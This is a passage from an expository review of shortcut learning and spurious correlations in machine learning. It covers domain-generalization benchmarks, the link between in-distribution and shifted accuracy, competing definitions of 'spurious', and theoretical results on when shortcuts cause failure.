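If causes mattered in practice, training methods designed around them should do better than ordinary training on data from new sources. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this with DomainBed, a common set of experiments covering seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing each algorithm's settings. Carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best methods on every dataset.

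They also argued that a method for handling data from unseen sources is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Settings chosen by looking at results from the new source use information an engineer would not have before deployment. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) applies the same approach to models that combine several kinds of input. It attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

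Later work has questioned how well such comparisons measure performance on unseen sources. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that pretrained weights may contain information about the test source. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, raise a similar problem for models trained on data from across the web, which may include the kinds of images that a test treats as new. Either problem could make ordinary training look more robust than it is.

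The special methods have done better on datasets such as Colored-MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) attributes this to spurious features that are simple and shift strongly, whereas the shifts in DomainBed tend to be subtle and involve many features at once. The advantage can be small even on coloured digits. In the paper's version of that task, with 500 training images, invariant risk minimisation reached 72% accuracy on shifted data and ordinary training reached 69%. With 2,000 images, they reached 91% and 90%.

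### Tissue slides and other exceptions

The task in the Camelyon17 dataset is to decide whether a small patch of a lymph node slide contains tumour tissue. The training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from another. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) suggests that traces of staining or sample collection act as spurious features.

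Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship here between held-out accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The range stayed wide when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so variation between random seeds can't explain all of it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which means training on heavily altered copies of the images, narrowed the range considerably but did not eliminate it.

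Part of the variation may come from the test set. Many patches from one slide look alike, so a large number of patches may be no more informative than a much smaller number of independent images. When Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few photographs, accuracy under distribution shift became more variable.

Adding independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images produced another exception, with R² falling to 0.44. R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs. The paper's theory predicts this difference, because changing the shape of the clouds of data points can break the linear relationship, while enlarging them evenly does not.

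None of these exceptions reverses the trend, but Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found reversals on Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets. In these cases, models with higher held-out accuracy did worse on shifted data. No such cases appeared in an earlier large study. The results may differ because Teney, Lin and colleagues compared a more varied selection of models, and a trade-off between features can't show up among models that all rely on the same ones.

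### How a tight line can coexist with seed variation

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 varied widely in accuracy on pixelated images, and their held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which would do better. This is compatible with a tight linear relationship between the two accuracies across a wider range of models, because R² depends on how much the compared models vary in held-out accuracy. If *v* is the variance of rescaled held-out accuracy and *e*² is the variance of the scatter around the line, then R² = slope² × *v* / (slope² × *v* + *e*²).

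Suppose many different cow classifiers follow the slope-1 line from the farm example with a scatter of 0.05 on the rescaled axis, or about 1.8 percentage points around a farm accuracy of 69%. We can compare the whole collection with repeated runs of one classifier, assuming both have the same scatter.

| | Many different classifiers | Repeated runs of one classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Two thirds between 69.1% and 93.3% | About 84.1%, standard deviation 0.1 points |
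| Standard deviation after rescaling | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Scatter around the line | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| R² | 0.99 | 0.007 |

A run that scores 0.1 points higher than another on held-out data should score only about 0.15 points higher at the farm, a difference too small to detect amid a scatter of 1.8 points. The held-out score can therefore distinguish a good classifier from a poor one, but it cannot identify the better of two reruns. Sampling noise in the held-out test makes choosing between reruns even harder.

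Some recent studies avoid mixing the two comparisons. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) does not compute a single correlation over all its training runs, because large changes in architecture or settings could dominate it. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests whether language models that do well on one shifted test also do well on another, after removing the part of each score that in-distribution performance predicts, which would otherwise account for most of the correlation.

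Models with similar validation scores can perform differently on a test even when the engineer knows which spurious feature to check. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that, on one dataset, such models differed noticeably on a test measure that accounts for subgroups, though the model with the highest validation score still did best. When an automatic method's subgroup labels replaced the true ones, choosing a model by validation score was no better than choosing at random.

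Camelyon17 is a much larger exception. Accuracy at the new hospital ranges from 50% to 95%, a distance of 1.6 on the rescaled axis and more than 30 times the scatter in the farm example. Even a model that leads by several points in held-out accuracy may therefore lose that lead at the new hospital.

### Benchmarks without a harmful change

Ordinary and shifted accuracy can also fall on a line because the shift does not make the models' shortcuts harmful. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this is true of most of the leading benchmarks. On such a benchmark, ordinary training can produce the model with the best shifted accuracy even if that model relies on a spurious correlation.

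Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, had already stated a condition for a valid benchmark. The non-causal correlation must reverse in the shifted data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. They showed that benchmarks with a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data.

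A small example shows how weak the link between background and label must be before a model that uses the background does worse than one that ignores it. Suppose shape and background each give a reading with a standard deviation of 1 and independent noise. In the training data, both readings average +1 for cows and −1 for camels. In the test data, shape is unchanged, but the background averages +*s* for cows and −*s* for camels. On the test data, a model that adds the two readings has accuracy Φ((1 + *s*)/√2), where Φ is the inverse of the probit transform, and a model that uses shape alone has accuracy Φ(1).

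| Background signal *s* in the test | Shape and background | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The background has to lose almost 60% of its signal before using it does any harm. On a benchmark with *s* at 0.7, the shift is real and the first model loses accuracy, but the held-out test still ranks the two models correctly. Results on such a benchmark can't show which model would fail if the background reversed.

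Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case of the kind that Salaudeen and colleagues want benchmarks to include. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss patients who have not yet been treated. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest finding more such tests by looking for datasets in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, changed the correlations.

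Their advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line suits researchers comparing methods for resisting shortcuts. Benchmarks selected this way can't show how often harmful shifts occur in use, because they were chosen for lacking a line. The lines in existing benchmarks don't prove that harmful shifts are rare either, because nobody chose those benchmarks as a representative sample of deployments. An engineer whose deployment resembles the row with *s* at 0.7 should still choose the model with the higher held-out score.

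*ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data, provides independent evidence that strong spurious correlations make accuracy harder to predict. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups combined a category with a strongly correlated attribute. They did not fail on a different dataset that the researchers divided by category alone, without such a correlation.

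### Averages that hide subsets

A benchmark may also contain a harmful shift that affects only some of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such examples with a method called OODSelect:

1. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the architecture, pretraining and settings.
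2. For every model, they recorded its held-out accuracy and which of the shifted examples it classified correctly.
3. They fixed a subset size *S* and gave each shifted example a weight between 0 and 1.
4. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible, with a penalty proportional to the squared difference between *S* and the sum of the weights.

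For each shifted dataset, the table gives the correlation across models on the full dataset and the largest reported subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Correlation, full set | Largest subset with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, one new hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) |
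| Camelyon17, another new hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) |
| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) |

The strong correlations for Camelyon17 seem to contradict Miller and colleagues. A wider range of models might explain them, as in the farm example. At the hospital where the correlation was 0.80, the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme models, was only 0.48.

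The chest X-ray models learned from four collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and the shifted data came from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. On the subset of 55,000 images, the correlation was −0.60 in the main analysis and −0.46 in the paper's detailed results, and on a subset of 30,000 it was −0.99. The models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions affecting the lining of the lungs (pleura) and on patients with a widened central chest area. One category of pleural disease appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set, while the share of images with no finding hardly changed.

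The correlation can be negative on 77% of the images and strongly positive on all of them because the fall in accuracy on the 77% may be small. Suppose that a better model is two points less accurate on those 55,000 images and 20 points more accurate on the other 16,433. It makes 1,100 more errors on the first group and about 3,290 fewer on the second, so its overall accuracy is three points higher. A correlation near −1 means that accuracy falls consistently as held-out accuracy rises, even if it falls only slightly.

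The size of a subset can also be misleading. Suppose better models do worse on 5,000 images, and all models are equally accurate on another 50,000. Combining the two groups changes every model's accuracy in the same way, so the correlation stays nearly the same while the subset becomes eleven times as large. The 77% therefore doesn't measure the share of patients for whom a better model is worse, which could be much smaller.

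### Subsets selected for failure

Searching tens of thousands of images for a negative correlation could turn up one that holds only for the models used in the search, so Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models into three groups. They used 60% to select subsets of images, 20% to choose among those subsets, and the last 20% to measure the correlations they report. A subset that fit only the quirks of the first group would not have produced a negative correlation in the last.

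Related networks may share quirks, so they repeated the analysis without using any architecture family for both selection and testing. The chest X-ray correlation weakened but stayed negative. They also compared the chosen subsets with others of the same size. Random subsets usually kept a clear positive correlation, except some of the smallest. Small subsets of the images that models most often misclassified mostly gave correlations near zero, which suggests that the method was not just selecting difficult images. The evidence for this is weaker for chest X-rays, where the 7,500 most often misclassified images gave a correlation of −0.44.

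The same search found almost nothing in the sketches, so a dataset does not automatically contain a large subset with a negative correlation. For the other datasets, the researchers chose the subset of each size separately, yet the subsets overlapped from one size to the next more than arbitrary selections would.

These checks are good evidence that the pattern is a stable property of the images and not an accident of particular models. But the researchers divided only the models into separate groups, and used the same images for selection and testing. A stronger test would derive a description of the subset from some patients and check it on new ones. The researchers tried to generate such descriptions automatically, but the results were inconsistent. The cause is also uncertain, since wrong labels could produce the same pattern. A better model gives the true answer more often, and is marked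 wrong when the label is incorrect. The comparison with the most misclassified images makes wrong labels less likely as a general explanation, but doesn't rule them out for the chosen subsets.

Vision-language models, tested without training on these tasks, mostly had strong positive correlations on the chosen subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. As Salaudeen and colleagues say, this does not show that these models are immune. The held-out data and the chosen subset may both be unfamiliar to them, or both may have been in their training data.

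### Using the line at a new site

To make a forecast from the line, an engineer needs its slope and offset as well as the held-out score. In the farm example, these came from labelled results for two older classifiers, which a farm using its first classifier would not have. Miller and colleagues suggest that if one shift produces a line, similar shifts probably will too, but the engineer must judge which shifts are similar. Later researchers have tried to estimate the line from how often models agree on unlabelled data. The line can also depend on the kind of model. On the wildlife images, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, although both followed the same line on CIFAR-10 and on the satellite images.

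The forecast is also an average over the examples the older models were tested on. A hospital whose patients resemble the whole of MIMIC-CXR would have good reason to choose the X-ray model with the highest held-out accuracy, but a clinic for pleural disease would first need results from patients like its own. The model that is best on average could be one of the worst for those patients.

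## The view that shortcuts are named only after a failure

Researchers can use the linear relationship between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data to forecast how well a model will do after a shift, without knowing why models fail. Sceptics about shortcuts go further and doubt that "shortcut" and "spurious" name causes of failure. They think researchers see a model fail, find a correlation it relied on, and call that correlation spurious because they disapprove of it. If so, the word expresses a judgment and can't explain what went wrong.

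### Four grounds for calling a correlation bad

The main evidence for this view is a survey of how researchers use terms such as "shortcut". Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, searched a database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers. They screened a random 200, kept the 49 relevant ones, added 16 that other papers often cited, and developed a coding scheme from these 65. They then applied the scheme to the remaining search results, which added 222 papers, for a total of 287.

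In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, for example because a third thing causes both. Only 12 of the 287 papers (4%) used a causal definition. Bell and Wang found four other grounds for objecting to a correlation, and many papers gave more than one.

| Ground | What a model should use | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Correlations that hold in unseen data | 126 (44%) |
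| Relevance | Correlations that are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | Correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | Correlations that a person doing the task would use | 53 (18%) |

These grounds can conflict. Online abuse often targets minorities, so comments that mention a minority group are more likely to be toxic. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable, so a filter that uses it is acceptable on the ground of generalisability. It is not acceptable on the ground of harmfulness, because it also flags innocent comments that contain the word "gay". The relevance of the mention depends on whether the filter's task is to judge what a comment says or to pick out comments for a moderator to read. Human-likeness depends on which human we compare the filter with, since a careful reader would ignore the mention and a hurried one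 might not.

The causal definition doesn't settle such cases either. Bright nights and large tides go together because the phase of the moon affects both. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model could use moonlight to predict tides fairly well as long as the moon's orbit doesn't change.

The survey is good evidence that researchers mean different things by "spurious". Its percentages are less informative about definitions, because Bell and Wang often had to infer a paper's grounds for calling something spurious from its stated motivation. The search terms could also have missed causal research that uses words such as "confounding". And a survey of papers can't show whether any particular model relies on backgrounds.

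### The charge of circularity

Suppose the coastal farm asks why its cow classifier failed, and the engineer answers that it had learned a shortcut. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, which includes failure on other data, this means only that the classifier failed on data from elsewhere because it had learned a rule that fails there. "It classified by the background" is a much better answer, because it could be false and the engineer could have checked it in advance.

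Defining a shortcut by its failure still allows some prediction when the test and the deployment are different. A rule that failed on one set of beach photographs will probably fail on another. But anyone who says a rule fails to transfer has to specify the target data. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every possible dataset, so if correlations had to transfer to all data, every one would be spurious. They found that researchers rarely specify which data they mean.

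Geirhos and colleagues do not fully commit to the circular version. They also write that generalisation is not in itself part of shortcut learning, and that people usually discover shortcut learning when a model fails to generalise as intended. On that reading, the failure is a symptom of the unintended rule. But it is then hard to say which rule was intended, which they describe as "in the eye of the beholder".

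*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a correlation between a feature and the label as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is perfect. The definition does not mention failure, so one can still ask whether shortcuts lead to failure.

This answers the charge of circularity, but only by moving the judgment into the word "relevant", which doesn't help predict failures. To predict a failure, an engineer needs to know which features the model uses and whether their links to the label will change. A classifier that relies on shape will fail in thick fog, even if shape is relevant. Calling a feature spurious identifies the kind of reliance the designers object to, but doesn't change the prediction.

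### Attempts at a formal definition

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines spurious features by comparing two datasets instead of judging relevance. A feature is spurious if it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, but not during deployment. Surgical ink would be spurious for a model deployed at a clinic that marks every lesion. But applying the definition requires knowing how the feature relates to the target in deployment. The definition also excludes some features that a network may rely on because they are easier to learn. If shape always shows whether an animal is a cow, the background adds no information even in training, so it isn't spurious under this definition, even if the network relies on it.

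Hermann and colleagues measure how much more a model relies on a feature than the statistically best classifier does. This measure has the opposite gap. It detects a network that uses the background when shape would be enough. But it would show little or no bias in a model that followed colour on the coloured digits and then failed, because following colour was the most accurate rule for the training data.

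Li and colleagues define a shortcut by comparing one feature with another on pairs of examples. For background and shape, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take pairs of photographs that show the same animal on different backgrounds, and pairs that show different animals on the same background.
2. Score each pair 1 if the model gives both photographs the same answer and 0 if not, then subtract 1 if their true labels are the same.
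3. Average the scores for each kind of pair. Background is a shortcut relative to shape if the average is lower for the first kind than for the second, and half the difference is the shortcut bias.

The table applies this to the two cow classifiers from the first section and to a model that uses only the background. It assumes that a model's errors on the two photographs in a pair are independent.

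| | Background only | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same animal, different backgrounds | −1 | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| Same background, different animals | 1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Shortcut bias | 1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The measure ranks the models sensibly, and computing it requires no data from the farm. But Model B's ordinary mistakes count as reliance on the background, so the background meets the definition of a shortcut for Model B even though the model doesn't use the background at all.

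Li and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If a core feature exists and the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, then some feature is a shortcut for that model. They conclude that models almost inevitably face the risk of shortcut learning. The theorem could also be a sign that the definition is too broad. For a two-class task, any property with two values is a feature, including the model's own answer. If the model gives both answers, using its answer as the feature yields scores of −1 and 1, the largest possible bias. Saying that the model learned a shortcut then means only that it makes mistakes, so the explanation is circular again.

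### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Sceptics can also argue that no feature is spurious in itself. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether adversarial examples, the tiny alterations that change a model's answer, are as meaningless as they look. They altered each training photograph very slightly, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They then trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled photographs and tested them on unaltered ones with correct labels.

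| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence. In the random version, the alterations might have made visible features slightly informative about the new label. In the fixed version, however, all dogs are relabeled as, say, cats, so a network that learned from visible features would fail the ordinary test. The networks must have learned from patterns too faint for people to notice, and those patterns also predict the correct labels of ordinary photographs.

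Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to such alterations is partly a matter of human perspective. Training a network for accuracy does not favor ears or a tail over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see. They acknowledge that some adversarial examples exploit no predictive feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. Human and machine features are also not entirely separate. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a computer would give to adversarial images.

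The faint patterns improve accuracy on the ordinary test but become a weakness when someone deliberately alters the inputs. So whether a model that uses them will fail depends on whether anyone has a reason to attack it, and an engineer can't find that out by studying the patterns.

### "Pizza" and "amazing"

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the opposite position for language, arguing that every simple feature is spurious because no single word should carry information about the label in a language understanding task. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also follow a negation or be sarcastic, and a competent reader takes in the whole sentence. The paper concedes that a system meant only to classify reviews accurately should use the word. Whether "amazing" is spurious therefore depends on whether the aim is to classify reviews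 or to test understanding.

With their statistical test for such words, the same slight bias in data collection can go unnoticed in a small dataset and produce a significant correlation in a large one. Suppose a word is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the person collecting the data discards a share *r* of the negative reviews containing it. Positive reviews then make up 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining reviews with the word, or 52.6% if *r* is 10%. In 100 such reviews, the expected excess over 50% is about half a standard error, and in 10,000 it is more than five standard errors. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the words with the strongest evidence of a correlation included "for", "to" and "there".

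These weak correlations did affect models. Gardner and colleagues took a network trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input, comparing words with strong and weak evidence of a correlation with a label. The network gave the associated label a higher probability when the evidence was strong, by 8 to 15 percentage points depending on the label. Single words are unlike normal inputs, so this does not show how many real sentences the network gets wrong.

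Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that these correlations are not all alike, and distinguished whether a word predicts the label from whether changing the word would change the label. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both go with positive sentiment in a set of restaurant reviews. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the sentiment positive, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative.

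Neither property implies the other. If 70% of pizza reviews are positive and 30% of sushi reviews are, "pizza" predicts the label although replacing it would change nothing. For the reverse case, suppose four sentences are equally common:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| It was delicious | Positive |
| It wasn't delicious | Negative |
| It was disappointing | Negative |
| It wasn't disappointing | Positive |

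Half the sentences with "delicious" are positive, and so are half of those with "wasn't". Neither word alone predicts the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it. Such exact balance is very unlikely in real text, so almost every word will correlate with the label. Eisenstein recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though changing them would not affect it.

That advice doesn't cover negation, one of the best-known shortcuts in language data. Negation words predict the label "contradiction" in collections of sentence pairs, but adding "not" can also create a contradiction. Requiring a model to ignore such features would make it perform worse. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) treats them as a separate type and argues that they are the more common type in language tasks.

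Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) likewise concludes that, in data about which texts people prefer, no statistic computed from the text, the feature and the label can show whether a correlation reflects the quality of the writing or something else.

### Changing the feature before deployment

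Defenders of the shortcut explanation can accept that someone has to judge which features should not matter, as long as the rest of the definition is factual. They can say that a model uses a shortcut if changing such a feature changes the model's answer when the correct answer stays the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this kind of check an invariance test. For example, the engineer could paste the same cow onto grass and onto sand and compare the model's answers. The photographs of moles with and without surgical ink were another such test. The definition doesn't mention failure in use, so using it to predict failure is not circular.

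In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the procedure for text. One language model proposed surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and wrote a short program to detect each one. The researchers kept patterns that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edited each pattern out of example sentences, and another checked that the right answer had stayed the same. A pattern counted as a shortcut if removing it clearly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label.

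BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns found in one collection of sentence pairs, and a related model, RoBERTa, relied on six. These results were the same for all three random seeds. Neither model relied on a pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when it was present. Predictions based only on correlations in the training data would therefore have been wrong about that pattern for both models, and about three others for RoBERTa.

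Ravuru and Srivastava used the method to test 13 sentiment-word patterns across two film-review datasets and found that BERT relied on none of them. They expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the task measures. But an edit that removes "amazing" and keeps the review positive will probably replace it with another favourable word. A model that merely counts favourable words would therefore pass the test, so the result does not answer Gardner and colleagues' argument.

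The edits also did not always preserve the correct label. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 did. The procedure often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect can overstate the contribution of any one pattern. It can test only patterns that a person or language model can write down as a rule, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or style.

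## Whether a learned shortcut is enough to cause failure

Testing a model on altered inputs can show that it uses a shortcut, even if it has never failed. Whether it will fail is a separate question. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Hongmin Li, 2026) answers it for a learner with only two features, and distinguishes attraction, adoption and failure. Attraction means training gives the shortcut some positive weight. Adoption means the model's answers follow the shortcut whenever it disagrees with the core feature. Failure means the model's answers are wrong more often at a new site than answers based on the core feature would be.

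### Attraction without adoption

In the model, each example has a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features that take the same two values. The core feature has the same relationship to the label at every site, while the shortcut's relationship varies between sites. If either feature has a correlation of *r* with the label, it matches the label in (1 + *r*)/2 of examples, so a feature with a correlation of 0.8 matches the label 90% of the time. The learner multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. Training minimises cross-entropy plus a ridge penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

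Li's first theorem covers the case where the core feature always equals the label. If the shortcut's average correlation in training is between 0 and 1, the trained model gives the shortcut a positive weight but the core feature a larger one. When the two disagree, the prediction follows the core feature, so the model makes no errors at any site.

The proof considers two kinds of training example. When the core and shortcut features agree, the margin in favour of the right answer is the sum of their weights, *u*. When they disagree, the margin is the core weight minus the shortcut weight, *v*. The training objective splits into one part that depends only on *u* and another that depends only on *v*. Training makes both margins positive because the core feature is always right, and makes *u* larger than *v* because the features agree more often than they disagree. The shortcut's weight, (*u*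 − *v*)/2, is therefore positive but smaller than the core feature's weight, (*u* + *v*)/2.

With a shortcut correlation of 0.8 and a ridge penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squares, the weights are 1.36 for the core feature and 0.69 for the shortcut, so their sum *u* is 2.05 and their difference *v* is 0.67. The model assigns a probability of 89% to the right answer when the features agree and 66% when they don't. At a site where the shortcut always indicated the wrong answer, the model would be less confident but still always right.

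This result depends on the two features having the same scale. In the earlier example, the background entered the model at three times the scale of shape and outweighed it by 8.1 to 1 after the first step. A heavy ridge penalty would keep the weights close to that ratio, and the model would rely on the background even though shape was a perfect predictor.

### Adoption, with failure at one site and success at another

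The second theorem covers a core feature that is sometimes wrong. It assumes that the feature's correlation with the label is γ at every site and that its errors are independent of the shortcut's. If the shortcut's average correlation in training exceeds γ, the trained model's prediction always matches the shortcut. At a site where the shortcut's correlation is ρ, the model's error rate is higher than the core feature's by (γ − ρ)/2. The model does worse than the core feature if ρ is below γ, and worse than chance if ρ is below 0.

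Li illustrates this with a core correlation of 0.55 and a training shortcut correlation of 0.80. The core feature is then right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. Only the shortcut is right on 20.25% of training examples (0.90 × 0.225), and only the core feature is right on 7.75% (0.775 × 0.10), so a learner that has to choose between them should follow the shortcut.

The trained model does so because any pair of weights in which the core feature's is larger can't be the best. Swapping the two weights leaves the ridge penalty the same and lowers the cross-entropy by (0.80 − 0.55)/2, or 0.125, times the difference between them.

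Once the model has adopted the shortcut, its error rate at any site is (1 − ρ)/2, while the core rule's error rate is (1 − 0.55)/2 = 0.225 at every site.

| Site | Shortcut correlation ρ | Model's error | Core rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.80 | (1 − 0.80)/2 = 10% | 22.5% |
| Weaker shortcut | 0.70 | (1 − 0.70)/2 = 15% | 22.5% |
| Break-even | 0.55 | (1 − 0.55)/2 = 22.5% | 22.5% |
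| Reversed shortcut | −0.30 | (1 + 0.30)/2 = 65% | 22.5% |

The same model scores 7.5 points higher than the intended rule at one new site and 42.5 points lower at another, even though its training data and weights are identical in both cases.

The theorem also roughly accounts for the results on the coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues used. The digit's correlation with the label was 0.5 and colour's averaged 0.7 in training, so the model should rely on colour, which would give a test accuracy of 10%. The actual accuracy after ordinary training was 17.1%.

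In this model, only the average shortcut correlation across the training data matters. Two equally large training sites with correlations of 0.95 and 0.65 produce the same predictor as two sites at 0.80, even though the difference between the first two shows that the shortcut is unstable. A shortcut is always adopted here through structural mismatch, in the earlier sense, because it is the better guide to the training labels. The model leaves out the other case, in which a shortcut is adopted because it is easier to learn.

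### When reliance must raise the error

A result in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* gives a condition under which relying on a spurious feature always does harm. Let *h* be the model's output for an example and *y* the correct value. Let *h̄* be the model's average output at the new site over all examples with the same core feature. The condition is that, at the new site, the spurious feature carries no information about *y* beyond what the core feature already provides. The mean squared error then splits into two parts:

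mean of (*h* − *y*)² = mean of (*h̄* − *y*)² + mean of (*h* − *h̄*)²

The second part is the variation in the output that comes from the spurious feature. It can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the model relies on that feature.

Suppose a cow classifier gives cows a score of 0.9 on grass and 0.3 on sand, and the correct score is 1. At the new site, half the cows stand on grass and half on sand. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. Of that, 0.16 comes from the average score being 0.6 instead of 1, and 0.09 comes from the background moving the score 0.3 either way.

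The equation compares a model with an averaged version of itself, not with a model trained to ignore the background, which might be better or worse than either. It also concerns squared error, which can rise without changing the classifier's answers. If the two scores were 0.9 and 0.7, the background would still add to the squared error, but the classifier would call every animal in the example a cow. Similarly, in Li's first theorem, relying on the shortcut lowers the model's confidence at some sites but causes no mistakes.

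The condition is also strict, because in Li's noisy model it holds only at a site where the shortcut's correlation is exactly 0. At any other site, the equation has a third term, equal to minus twice the average covariance between output and label among examples with the same core feature. At the site with a correlation of 0.70, this term is negative and large enough to make the shortcut worth using. At the site with a correlation of −0.30, it is positive, so a reversed shortcut does more damage than an uninformative one.

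### A removal that leaves the right answer unchanged

One way to test whether a shortcut causes errors is to remove it and see whether the errors disappear. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* reports an unusually clean test of this kind. The task is to predict which of two search programs will find the better solution to an optimisation problem, using 59 features computed from sample solutions and their scores. Both programs use only the ranking of the scores, so the researchers could stretch the scores unevenly while keeping their order, without changing how either program performed. The stretching altered 23 of the 59 features.

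The table gives R² for the predictions. A negative value means that they are worse than always guessing the average.

| Features given to the model | Familiar types of problem | The same, with stretched scores | A new type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59, from the scores | 0.85 | 0.23 | −0.86 |
| The 36 that stretching can't alter | 0.45 | 0.45 | – |
| All 59, from the ranks of the scores | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.70 |

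The correct answers were the same in the first two columns, so the whole fall from 0.85 to 0.23 on the stretched problems must come from the shortcut, the model's reliance on features that stretching alters. Computing the features from ranks removed that reliance and eliminated the loss, but it lowered R² on the ordinary test by 0.19. The model still made no useful predictions for a type of problem missing from the training data.

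### Age and race in medical images

A suspect feature is harder to remove when it is the patient's age, which affects both the image and the risk of disease. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of age information in a network instead of deleting age from the X-rays. They started with the task of detecting effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

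1. They gave the network a second output that predicted the patient's age from the same internal features.
2. They strengthened the training signal from this output in some runs, which put more age information into the features, and reversed it in others, which took age information out. With 25 settings and five runs of each, they had 125 models.
3. They measured how accurately a new predictor could recover age from each model's features.
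4. They measured how much each model's rates of detection and false alarms changed with age, and checked whether models with more age information were also more unequal.

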